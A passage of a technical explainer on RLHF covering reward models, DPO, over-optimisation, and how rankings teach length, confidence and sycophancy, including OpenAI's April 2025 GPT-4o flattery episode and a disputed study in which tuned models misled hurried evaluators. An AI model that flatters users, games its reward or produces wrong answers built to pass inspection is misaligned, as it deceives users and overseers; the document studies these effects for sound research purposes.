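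When a labeller ranks nine outputs, each output appears in eight comparisons. Shuffling scatters these across the dataset, so the reward model updates its parameters on the same text up to eight times in a single pass. The eight comparisons are also strongly correlated because one labeller made them in one sitting. If that labeller misread an output, every comparison involving it may be wrong in the same direction. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward model overfitted quickly whenever it saw data more than once, while changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference.

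Their solution was to use all the comparisons from one prompt in a single update. The reward model scores each output once, and the developer computes every comparison from those scores. Ouyang and colleagues report much better accuracy on held-out comparisons, though they don't give the figures. This method also saves computation, because the reward model processes nine outputs once each instead of processing them again for each of 36 comparisons.

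They also divided each prompt's total loss by its number of comparisons. Without this, a prompt with nine outputs would count six times as much as a prompt with four, just because the labeller ranked a longer list. Each update used 64 prompts and so up to 2,304 comparisons, but these comparisons reflected the opinions of at most 64 people.

### Treating the ranking as a whole

An alternative is to model the whole ranking with the Plackett–Luce model, in which a labeller picks the best of the four outputs, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. At each step, the probability of picking an output is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to the score of each output still available. With only two outputs, this becomes the Bradley–Terry model.

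For the scores used above, the probability of picking A first is 4.48/(4.48 + 1.65 + 1.65 + 0.61), or 53%. The probability that B and C then both come before D, in either order, is 62%. The labeller's ranking therefore has a probability of 33% under the model. Multiplying the five Bradley–Terry probabilities gives only 25%, because it treats the comparisons as independent. In fact, a labeller who puts A above B is more likely to put A above D as well.

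Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that the estimated scores approach the true scores as the number of rankings grows, whether the rankings are split into pairs or used whole. Splitting requires more rankings to reach the same precision, because estimates from pairs vary more from one sample of rankings to another. The proof assumes that rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model and that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, and the supporting experiments used simulated data.

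*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) also indicates how much the pairs overlap. Under the Plackett–Luce model, comparisons are independent if they have no outputs in common, so at most four of the 36 comparisons in a ranking of nine outputs are independent of one another. The others still add information, but it is not independent. In principle, a developer could get four independent verdicts on whether A is better than B by having a labeller rank four copies of each. The paper calls this improbable with a human labeller, who would notice the copies.

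That objection applies to more than the trick with copies. The Plackett–Luce model assumes that the odds of choosing one output over another don't depend on which other outputs are shown, and that labellers choose as carefully near the bottom of the ranking as at the top. A labeller faced with nine outputs may well pick out the best and the worst and order the middle carelessly. If so, a developer might gain less from modelling the whole ranking than the theory predicts.

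### From scores to a policy

Once the reward model is trained, the developer tunes the policy to maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model).

The second term is the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is usually the SFT model. It is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each output from the policy, we calculate the ratio of the probability that the policy gives it to the probability that the starting model gives it, then take the logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms over the policy's outputs, and β sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

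Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02. If tuning makes an output 100 times more likely, the natural logarithm of that ratio is 4.6 and the penalty is 0.09. Under the Bradley–Terry model, labellers would prefer an output whose reward is 0.09 higher about 52% of the time. The policy could therefore make such a large change in probability for a benefit that labellers would hardly notice.

The policy that maximises this objective gives each output its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose A and B are the only possible outputs and start out equally likely, and labellers prefer A 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1. With β at 1, the tuned policy produces A 73% of the time, matching the labellers. With β at 0.1, it produces A more than 99.99% of the time. A real training run may stop well short of this solution,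 but a low β still pushes a moderate preference towards near certainty.

### Tuning on comparisons directly

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model by running this formula backwards. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, set out the derivation. If the best policy multiplies each starting probability by e^(r/β), then the reward for an output must be

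r = β × log(policy probability / starting probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the last term cancels. The developer can put the remaining terms into the same loss as before and train the policy on labellers' comparisons, without generating new outputs or using reinforcement learning.

If labellers preferred A to B and β is 0.1, the loss starts at 0.69, because the policy is the same as the starting model before training and the implied gap is 0. If training then doubles the probability of A and halves the probability of B, the gap becomes 0.1 × (log 2 + log 2) = 0.14, which corresponds to a 53% preference, and the loss falls to 0.63. To reach a 73% preference, the odds of A over B would have to grow about 20,000-fold. For long answers, small changes per token are enough to produce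 this growth, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Spread over 200 tokens, it amounts to a change of about 5% per token.

DPO is simpler than training with a reward model and takes less compute, but it learns only from outputs that labellers have already compared. A reward model can score new kinds of output, though the scores may be unreliable. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected outputs, so the policy can reduce it by making both less likely, as long as the rejected output's probability falls faster. The lost probability then goes to other outputs, which may not appear in the data at all.

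Researchers have often seen DPO make the preferred outputs less likely during training. Rafailov and colleagues found that the policy first improved as this happened and then got worse after a certain point, so the drop in likelihood wasn't harmful in itself.

### When the score rises and quality falls

A policy tuned too hard against a reward model will eventually exploit the reward model's mistakes, a problem researchers call over-optimisation. Suppose labellers consistently rank simpler explanations of the moon landing for a six-year-old above complicated ones. The reward model learns to score simple words highly, and at first this improves the policy's answers. But nobody ranked an answer so simple that it leaves out the Moon, and the reward model may score that answer even higher. If the policy starts giving such answers, the predicted preference keeps rising while labellers' real preference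 falls.

Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall in quality by itself. Suppose each score is the true quality plus some noise, and both vary by the same amount. An output that scores two points above average can then be expected to be only one point above average in true quality, because selecting for high scores also favours outputs whose noise happened to raise their score. Well-behaved noise makes the gains smaller than they look but doesn't reverse them, so for quality to get worse, the reward model must make systematic mistakes. Rafailov and colleagues describe the two usual explanations. The reward model may give high scores to poor outputs unlike any in its training data, or it may have learned to reward a feature, such as length, that merely tended to accompany good outputs.

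Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of this effect with GPT-3 models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers held back 10% of these and trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on the rest. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

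They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n outputs and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The gold score first rose and then fell with both methods, and these curves fitted the results well:

| Method | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d(α − β d) |
| Reinforcement learning | d(α − β log d) |

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and this β is unrelated to the penalty. On the best-of-n curve, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. On the reinforcement learning curve, it falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n curve after seeing data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

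Training proxies on more comparisons raised gold scores and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons brought no improvement, whereas training once on four times as many improved results substantially.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the widely used penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't improve the gold score a policy reached at a given distance from that model. The penalty worked like stopping the training early. They warn that this result could depend heavily on their training settings, but it suggests that the penalty limits the damage from a flawed reward model without correcting the flaws.

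Zhu and colleagues construct theoretical cases in which a policy that always chooses the highest-scoring output stays worse than the best policy by at least a fixed amount, however many comparisons the developer collects. Their remedy is to lower the scores of outputs that the data hardly cover. They suggest that OpenAI's penalty can do this, since the starting model rarely produces such outputs.

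### Newer measurements

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it was not obvious that it would have the same problem. Rafailov and colleagues tested this by tuning three sizes of language model to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods. They varied the strength of the penalty and used GPT-4's judgements to measure how often each model's summaries beat those in the dataset.

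All three methods over-optimised. Letting the policy move further from the starting model improved its summaries up to a point, then made them worse. The policies with the most freedom to move performed best after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, started to over-optimise almost immediately, while the largest, with 6.9 billion, was less prone to it. A variant called IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the two outputs instead of an ever wider one, degraded less than DPO.

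They also found little or no relationship between how accurately a DPO model predicted preferences and how good its summaries were. A developer therefore can't rely on accuracy on held-out comparisons to decide when to stop training. However, GPT-4's judgments have their own biases, so the exact position of the peak might differ with human judges.

Neither study gave a formula for how the best achievable quality depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They start from a simplified model in which the true quality of each output is an independent random draw from a bell curve. The average gain from tuning, in standard deviations of quality, then can't exceed

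√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all outputs that would be relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Allowing more divergence is useless if the comparisons can't identify better outputs, and more comparisons are useless if the policy can't move towards those outputs.

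The logarithm makes the limit rise very slowly. For a limit of four standard deviations, K must be 8 and pM about 1,500. For a limit of eight, K must be 32 and pM about 40 trillion. This is because extreme values, such as extreme heights, are rare in a bell curve. The best of 100 random draws is about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 10,000 is only about 3.9 above.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model to label up to 300,000 comparisons, and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They then ran best-of-n sampling with up to 8,192 outputs per prompt and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy reached. For the smallest proxy, these are the shares of the variation in peak scores that four possible curves explained:

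| Peak score grows with | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 99.2% |
| log M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

The data clearly rule out growth that is linear in M or proportional to its square root, but they barely distinguish the proposed formula, √(log M), from log M. When the researchers added enough noise to reverse about a third of the labels, log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy and √(log M) fitted better for the larger ones. The difference is small for a developer. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 600,000 would add about 9% of the improvement gained between 600 and 300,000 under √(log M), and about 11% under log M.

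If this holds for human labellers, a shortage of comparisons matters much less to a developer who already has hundreds of thousands than to one who has a few thousand. But the experiment increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so it doesn't show what more rankings of the same prompts would achieve. Every comparison also came from one fixed starting policy, so fresh rankings of an improved policy's outputs might help more than the curve implies.

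Aouad and colleagues also conclude that the KL divergence a developer allows should grow roughly with log(pM), but this is hard to apply to a real training run. Nobody knows p, and the researchers only selected or reweighted outputs from the starting model instead of training a policy. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces far more divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a limit that suits one method won't suit the other.

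Both sets of gold-model experiments also define true quality as whatever the gold model prefers. If the gold model and the proxy share a flaw, such as favouring confident errors, the policy can exploit it without lowering its gold score. Aouad and colleagues propose testing human preferences and actual policy training next. For now, a developer can look for the peak by saving copies of the policy during tuning, asking labellers to compare the copies' outputs, and stopping when labellers no longer prefer the later copy.

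## Finding what the rankings taught by accident

A ranking doesn't record the labeller's reasons, so a reward model trained on rankings learns whatever the preferred outputs have in common. That includes quality, but it may also include length, formatting, a confident tone or agreement with the user, which are all much easier to detect than truth. If one of these traits accompanies the preferred output often enough, the reward model can learn to score the trait itself, which researchers call a shortcut. Tuning then makes the policy produce more of that trait.

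### How a slight lean becomes a habit

Suppose labellers prefer the longer of two outputs 55.7% of the time, and the reward model learns nothing else from them. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this gives a reward gap of 0.23. If the policy starts out equally likely to give a short or a long answer, and the developer tunes it to the optimum with a penalty β of 0.1, it will give the long answer 91% of the time. With β at 0.02, as for InstructGPT, it will almost never give the short one. Real training usually stops earlier, and other qualities also affect the score. Even so, tuning can greatly amplify a preference that is hard to notice in the rankings.

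A trait can get into the rankings for three different reasons, shown here for long answers:

| Why longer outputs rank higher | Example | Did the labeller make a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers like the trait | A long answer seems more generous, even when it repeats itself | Not if users like it too |
| Labellers use it as a sign of quality they can't check | A long answer about tax looks well researched | Yes, whenever the sign misleads them |
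| It accompanies quality in the sampled outputs | The long answers happened to include a step that the short ones left out | No |

More careful labelling would not help in the last case, because every ranking is already right. "Longer is better" and "complete is better" fit the comparisons equally well, so the reward model can learn the wrong one. The error shows up only when the policy starts writing long answers that still leave out the step.

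Much of the best-known research on these effects dates from 2023 and 2024 and tested models that developers have since replaced. It is now useful mainly as evidence of how rankings produce these effects.

### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of RLHF's apparent improvement came from longer outputs. They tuned 7-billion-parameter models on three public datasets. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to open questions. Stack contains technical questions, with preferences inferred from readers' upvotes. RLCD contains conversations, with preferences generated by prompting a model for better and worse replies.

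| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer output | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after tuning (tokens) | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

In WebGPT, preferred outputs were only slightly more likely to be the longer ones, yet the reward model's scores for answers to the same prompt correlated strongly with length. To isolate the effect of length, the researchers grouped outputs of similar length and compared rewards before and after tuning within each group. The average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within the groups, so nearly all the gain came from longer outputs.

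The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored outputs only on how close they came to a target length. Simulated annotators, built from OpenAI's models, preferred the resulting WebGPT model to the SFT model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. On RLCD, they preferred the model trained with the length formula 64% of the time and the ordinary RLHF model 63%.

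These judges may favour long answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. The WebGPT model tuned for length averaged 118 tokens, about half as many as the ordinary RLHF model. Picking the longest of eight SFT outputs gave 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the SFT model ruled out easy ways of adding length, such as repetition, pushing the policy towards more descriptive answers.

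They also looked at why the reward models relied so heavily on length. For most comparisons, the scores given to the two outputs stayed close together throughout training. The wide gaps were mostly on comparisons where the longer output was preferred, and when a reward model was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer output higher. The reward models therefore seem to have learned the length shortcut from a fairly small number of easy comparisons, and little from the rest.

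WebGPT is the only one of the three datasets in which people compared the outputs directly, and its reward model was the least accurate. A reward model that learns more about quality should rely less on length. That fits the results on Stack, where the gain that didn't come from length was larger, although the SFT model's answers there were already near the length limit and couldn't grow much.

### Confidence

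Labellers may prefer a confident answer because they mistake confidence for knowledge. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this by giving models hidden instructions to answer in either an authoritative or a cautious, uncertain way. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of the outputs, another marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness. The researchers carefully checked a subset of the outputs themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

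Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but they missed more in assertive outputs. They reported more factual errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. The researchers thought cautious outputs had fewer errors because they tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68. This doesn't establish which caused which, since good answers may simply sound more confident. In a separate experiment on 900 outputs, the researchers estimated how much each kind of error lowered the quality rating. Refusing to answer lowered it most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. A reward model trained on such judgements would learn to penalise refusals much more strongly than factual errors.

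The evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive is thin. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had tuned with RLHF, was more assertive than other models at the same quality rating, but those models differed from it in many other ways. Hosking and colleagues call this result preliminary, and one of their examples is a hesitant response from Llama 2 that advises against making sloe gin at home.

### Agreement with the user

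A model that seeks approval in unwanted ways, for instance by accepting a user's false claim, is called sycophantic. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a cause in Anthropic's early helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of outputs on 23 traits, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. They then predicted people's choices with

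P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃),

where φ is 1 if A has more of a trait, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. Each α measures how much the trait matters when the others are held constant. The formula predicted 71.3% of choices in new data, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model (their term for a reward model) trained on the same dataset.

Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which response labellers preferred, though not always the best. The effect was small, as no single trait changed the probability of a response being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Labellers also favoured truthful responses.

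The researchers next wrote prompts around 266 misconceptions and tested the preference model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic model released in 2023. The model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. The bare corrections gave no explanation, so they may have scored lower for being unhelpful rather than for disagreeing. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored above the agreeable answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer still scored higher 45% of the time. To make the test hard, the researchers had used another preference model to select each agreeable answer from 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

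Some forms of sycophancy increased as reinforcement learning optimised Claude 2 against this preference model, but others decreased when the preference model was used to choose the best of up to 32 outputs. Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy before reinforcement learning began, so the rankings can't be its only source.

Their analysis controlled for truthfulness as GPT-4 judged it, but did not separate agreement with true beliefs from agreement with false ones. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, using a language model to classify the user's claim and score how far each output agreed with it. They analysed Anthropic's data, Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment, and Chatbot Arena, a website where people put questions to two models and vote for the better answer. The table shows how often the preferred output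 agreed more with the user's claim than the other output did, minus how often it agreed less, in percentage points.

| User's claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

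Much of the preference for agreement comes from cases in which the user is right, which is not a fault in the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple account that people teach models to flatter because they generally like agreement. The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid claims is an important exception. Voters there often judge answers to their own questions, and someone who has behaved badly in a quarrel may well prefer an answer that takes their side. But Chatbot Arena also uses different prompts and models, so the voter's role is only one possible explanation.

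Community Alignment's gap may be tiny partly because the researchers sampled its outputs to differ in values. In 70% of its comparisons, both outputs agreed with the user to the same degree, so labellers had little chance to reward agreement.

A weak lean may still be harmful. Excluding ties, labellers preferred the more agreeable output in 59% of Anthropic's comparisons, a stronger lean than the 55.7% for length in WebGPT. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these datasets, so their results don't show whether tuning would amplify the lean towards agreeable outputs.

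### Wrong answers that pass inspection

A policy might also learn to make its errors harder to find. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's outputs, from before and after tuning, on tasks with known answers. For reading comprehension, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether a model had chosen the correct one of two answers to a question about a long passage. For programming, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write tests and run it. Participants earned more money for correct judgements.

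The researchers tuned the reading model against two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. This was similar to how students had checked programs in a pilot study.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after tuning | All judgements that were wrong, before and after |
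|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar arguments | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

Tuning barely improved the models' accuracy, yet evaluators approved more of their outputs. In the first reading experiment, evaluators did worse than chance after tuning. They did not put in less effort, since they still used the full three minutes for reading and spent slightly more time than before on programming. The tuned reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The tuned programming model wrote code that was hard to follow but passed the evaluators' tests. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the model improved at the task and misled people far less often.

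The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too long to read in three minutes, so evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Many labellers also work quickly, but this is an extreme case.

A more serious objection comes from *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, in which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original paper's code and reported major bugs that made the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They fixed the problems in one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that these experiments show ordinary RLHF teaching models to do so.

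The numbers from Wen and colleagues are therefore not reliable estimates of what RLHF normally does. Their study does show that hurried evaluators can get worse at judging outputs without noticing, but a badly built reward may have been needed to produce outputs that exploited this weakness.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that caused ChatGPT to flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. The company finished the rollout on a Friday, changed the system prompt that Sunday night to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

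OpenAI published two explanations. In the shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* followed on 2 May 2025 with more detail. The update had combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

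A user who gives a thumbs-up judges one reply without guidance or an alternative to compare it with, and the reply is often to something they have just said about themselves. A trained labeller compares several replies to someone else's prompt and can follow an instruction to penalise flattery. According to OpenAI, user feedback can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the problem.

OpenAI never says what the primary signal was made of, though, so we can't conclude that labellers' rankings had been limiting the flattery. It says only that its reward signals come from various sources and cover things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed the thumbs signal to see whether the flattery disappeared.

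An invented example shows how a change in weights could have such an abrupt effect. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering reply 2 points higher. If user feedback has a weight of 20% and the primary signal 80%, the honest reply wins by 0.4 points (0.8 − 0.4). If the weight of user feedback rises to 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.2 points (0.8 − 0.6). Tuning can then make the model flatter users consistently, even though the flattering reply's advantage is small.

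OpenAI's checks before release had a similar weakness. The new model did well on the standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, as would be expected if it flattered them. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and be willing to block a release over a model's behaviour even when the trial results were good.

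### What newer models do

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 models, the newest of which included Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to get a model to agree when it shouldn't. Without any information about the user, the rate of such agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models. The average rate was 34.2% when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement and 14.0% when the user invited it.

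The researchers then put a paragraph describing the user just before the message, as an assistant with a memory feature might. The rate rose for every model, by 7 percentage points on average. It rose by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. When the paragraph described somebody else, the rate changed little.

This large variation suggests that tuning on human preferences doesn't inevitably make models sycophantic. The test doesn't show what the developers of the less sycophantic models did differently, and rankings may have played only a small part in the difference. The users were also synthetic and their messages were designed to invite sycophancy, so the rates don't indicate how often these models are sycophantic in ordinary use.

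### Auditing a dataset

A developer can start looking for accidental lessons before training. The simplest check is to count how often the preferred output is longer, has more headings and bullet points, contains fewer hedges or agrees more with the user. If a trait made no difference, it would appear about as often in preferred outputs as in rejected ones. Around 300 independent comparisons are enough to tell a 55.7% share from an even split.

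These traits often occur together, since a long answer is also likely to have more headings. A formula like the one Sharma and colleagues used can estimate the effect of each trait with the others held constant. The estimates are less reliable when two traits nearly always coincide, so Sharma and colleagues reported agreement with users' stated and implied views as one combined effect. When measuring the effect of agreement, the developer should also sort comparisons by whether the user was right, because an overall average can hide a problem like the one with invalid claims in Chatbot Arena.

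Counting can show that labellers prefer outputs with a certain trait, but not that the trait causes the preference. To test that, the developer can vary the trait while keeping the content the same. To test length, for example, one output could say in a single sentence to cool rice quickly, refrigerate it within an hour and eat it within a day, and another could repeat that advice three times in different words. The developer shows both to labellers in random order. If they choose each about half the time, length alone doesn't sway them, and longer outputs probably ranked higher because they also contained something useful. If they prefer the padded version, the developer can repeat the test with a checked list of facts beside the outputs. If the preference then disappears, this suggests that labellers had been using length as a sign of quality. If it remains, this suggests that they simply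 like longer outputs.

Editing is safer than asking a model to write a new answer in another style. When Hosking and colleagues asked for cautious answers, the share of refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%, and they had to exclude those answers from the main analysis.

Next, the developer can compare the reward model with a rule that always picks the longer output. In WebGPT the rule scored 55.7% and the reward model 61.5%, so length alone could account for about half of the reward model's advantage over guessing. Testing the reward model only on comparisons that the shorter output won also helps, because a model that relies on length will usually get these wrong, while one that has learned to judge quality should still do fairly well.

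Finally, the developer should compare the policy's outputs before and after tuning on the same prompts, including outputs of similar length. For a sample of prompts, the developer should either have people check the outputs slowly against sources or use prompts with known answers. If ordinary labellers approve of more outputs after tuning but these checks show no improvement, the policy is becoming more convincing without becoming more correct. Ordinary preference tests can't reveal this because the people judging them miss the same errors the labellers missed.

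### Corrections and their side effects

Singhal and colleagues tried several ways of reducing the effect of length. They balanced the data by discarding comparisons until, for each difference in length, the preferred output was shorter as often as it was longer. They also added pairs in which an answer to the right question is preferred to an answer to a different question, to teach the reward model that relevance matters. Other corrections changed the tuning rather than the data. The table gives the average output length in tokens for each method, followed by how often the simulated annotators preferred its outputs to those of ordinary RLHF.

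| Correction | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary RLHF) | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Balanced pairs | No result | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Mismatched pairs added | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
| Stronger penalty for leaving the SFT model | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Points deducted for length | Training failed | Training failed | 72, 44% |

Balancing worked very well on Stack, where answers became shorter than before tuning and the annotators liked them better. On WebGPT, it reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The reward model had apparently learned little besides length, and balancing also left it less data to learn from. On RLCD, balancing only lowered the correlation between reward and length from 0.67 to 0.62. No correction worked on all three datasets, though some of the losses may be exaggerated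 because the judges may favour length.

Longer answers are also sometimes better. A developer who removes all preference for length may get a model that leaves out the warning about reheating rice. Balancing is safest when the edit test has shown that labellers prefer padding, and riskier when longer outputs win because they contain more of what the user needs.

Agreement needs even more care, because if labellers penalised it in general, the model would learn to contradict users who are right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking and reweighting the data separately by whether the user's claim is valid, how open the user is to disagreement and what the claim is about. This preserves the reward for agreeing with true claims, but it requires someone to establish which claims are true.

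Revised guidance can address traits that labellers like or misread. Nvidia told its labellers to prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal outputs, and the contractors on Project Lily follow rules against flattery. But an instruction can also introduce a new fault. OpenAI suspected that InstructGPT hedged because it had told labellers to reward humility.

Another experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues shows how easily this could happen. They had a Claude model write marking rules for 20 appealing values, such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for supportiveness rewarded replies that validate the user's views, and those for social harmony discouraged contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. The researchers then tuned a small Llama model using a language model as the judge. For every value, rules that emphasised it led to more inappropriate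 agreement than rules that emphasised its opposite. The average rate was 39.9% with the former and 36.9% with the latter.

The effect was modest, and the researchers had searched for values likely to produce it. When they picked 20 values at random, the effects went in both directions. Human labellers might apply such rules with more common sense than a language model. Even so, guidance that asks for warmth should probably include an example of a warm reply that tells the user they are wrong.

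When labellers use confidence or length as a sign of quality, the most direct remedy is to help them check the facts with search tools, reference answers or a second model that points out possible errors. But the programmers in Wen and colleagues' study accepted nearly half of the tuned model's wrong programs even though they could run the code, because they didn't write the tests that would have exposed the errors. A second model may miss the same errors as the first, and labellers who trust it may stop looking for themselves.

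Checking also takes time. If it triples the time per comparison, a budget for 300,000 comparisons will cover only 100,000. In Aouad and colleagues' experiments with simulated labellers, a cut of that size would lose roughly 15–18% of the improvement gained between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Checking could still be worthwhile for medical questions, where it may reverse many rankings, but it may not be for short stories, where there is little to check.

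## Measuring how consistent the rankings are

Developers who pay for slower checking or clearer guidance need to know whether the rankings have become more reliable. Most report how often two labellers agree. This rate is easy to calculate but hard to interpret, because labellers' mistakes and differences in preference can lower it by the same amount.

### Four separate checks

A developer can compare a labeller's choices with another labeller's, with the researchers' own answers, or with the same labeller's choices on an earlier day. A developer can also look for cycles, in which a labeller prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. These checks can give very different results. Suppose one bad labeller tosses a coin for every comparison, and another always picks the longer output:

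| Check | Tosses a coin | Always picks the longer output |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with another labeller | 50% | About 56%, if the other labeller chooses as people did in WebGPT |
| Agreement with the researchers | 50% | Depends on how often the researchers favour length |
| Same choice when a comparison comes back | 50% | 100% |
| Sets of three outputs that form a cycle | 25% | 0% |

A labeller who always ranks longer outputs higher is perfectly repeatable and never produces a cycle, but isn't judging quality. Agreement with researchers is a better test of whether a labeller judges quality, but researchers also disagree with one another. In OpenAI's earlier project on summaries, researchers agreed on 73 ± 4% of comparisons, about as often as InstructGPT's labellers did.

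Cycles appear only when labellers see the pairs separately. Some come from random mistakes. A labeller who gets each comparison wrong 16% of the time will produce a cycle in about one in seven sets of three outputs. Others come from the guidance, such as the cycle produced by the "much more helpful" exception, and these recur however careful the labeller is. A reward model can't learn a cycle, because it gives each output a single score. With those three comparisons alone, it does best by scoring all three outputs equally.

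### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement is the share of comparisons on which two labellers choose the same output. Two people tossing coins would reach 50%, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement depends on how often each labeller chooses each option. If outputs appear in random order, each labeller should choose the first about half the time, which makes chance agreement 50%. The 72.6% agreement rate among InstructGPT's labellers then gives a kappa of 0.45.

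Correcting for chance agreement matters more when one answer is rare. Suppose two labellers each flag 2% of outputs as violent, and they agree on 97% of outputs. Almost all of that agreement is on outputs that neither of them flagged. They would agree on 96.1% of outputs by chance, so kappa is only 0.23.

When labellers also record how strongly they prefer an output, a weighted kappa can penalise large disagreements more than small ones. The quadratic version is

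weighted κ = 1 − (average squared difference between the two labellers) / (average squared difference under random pairing).

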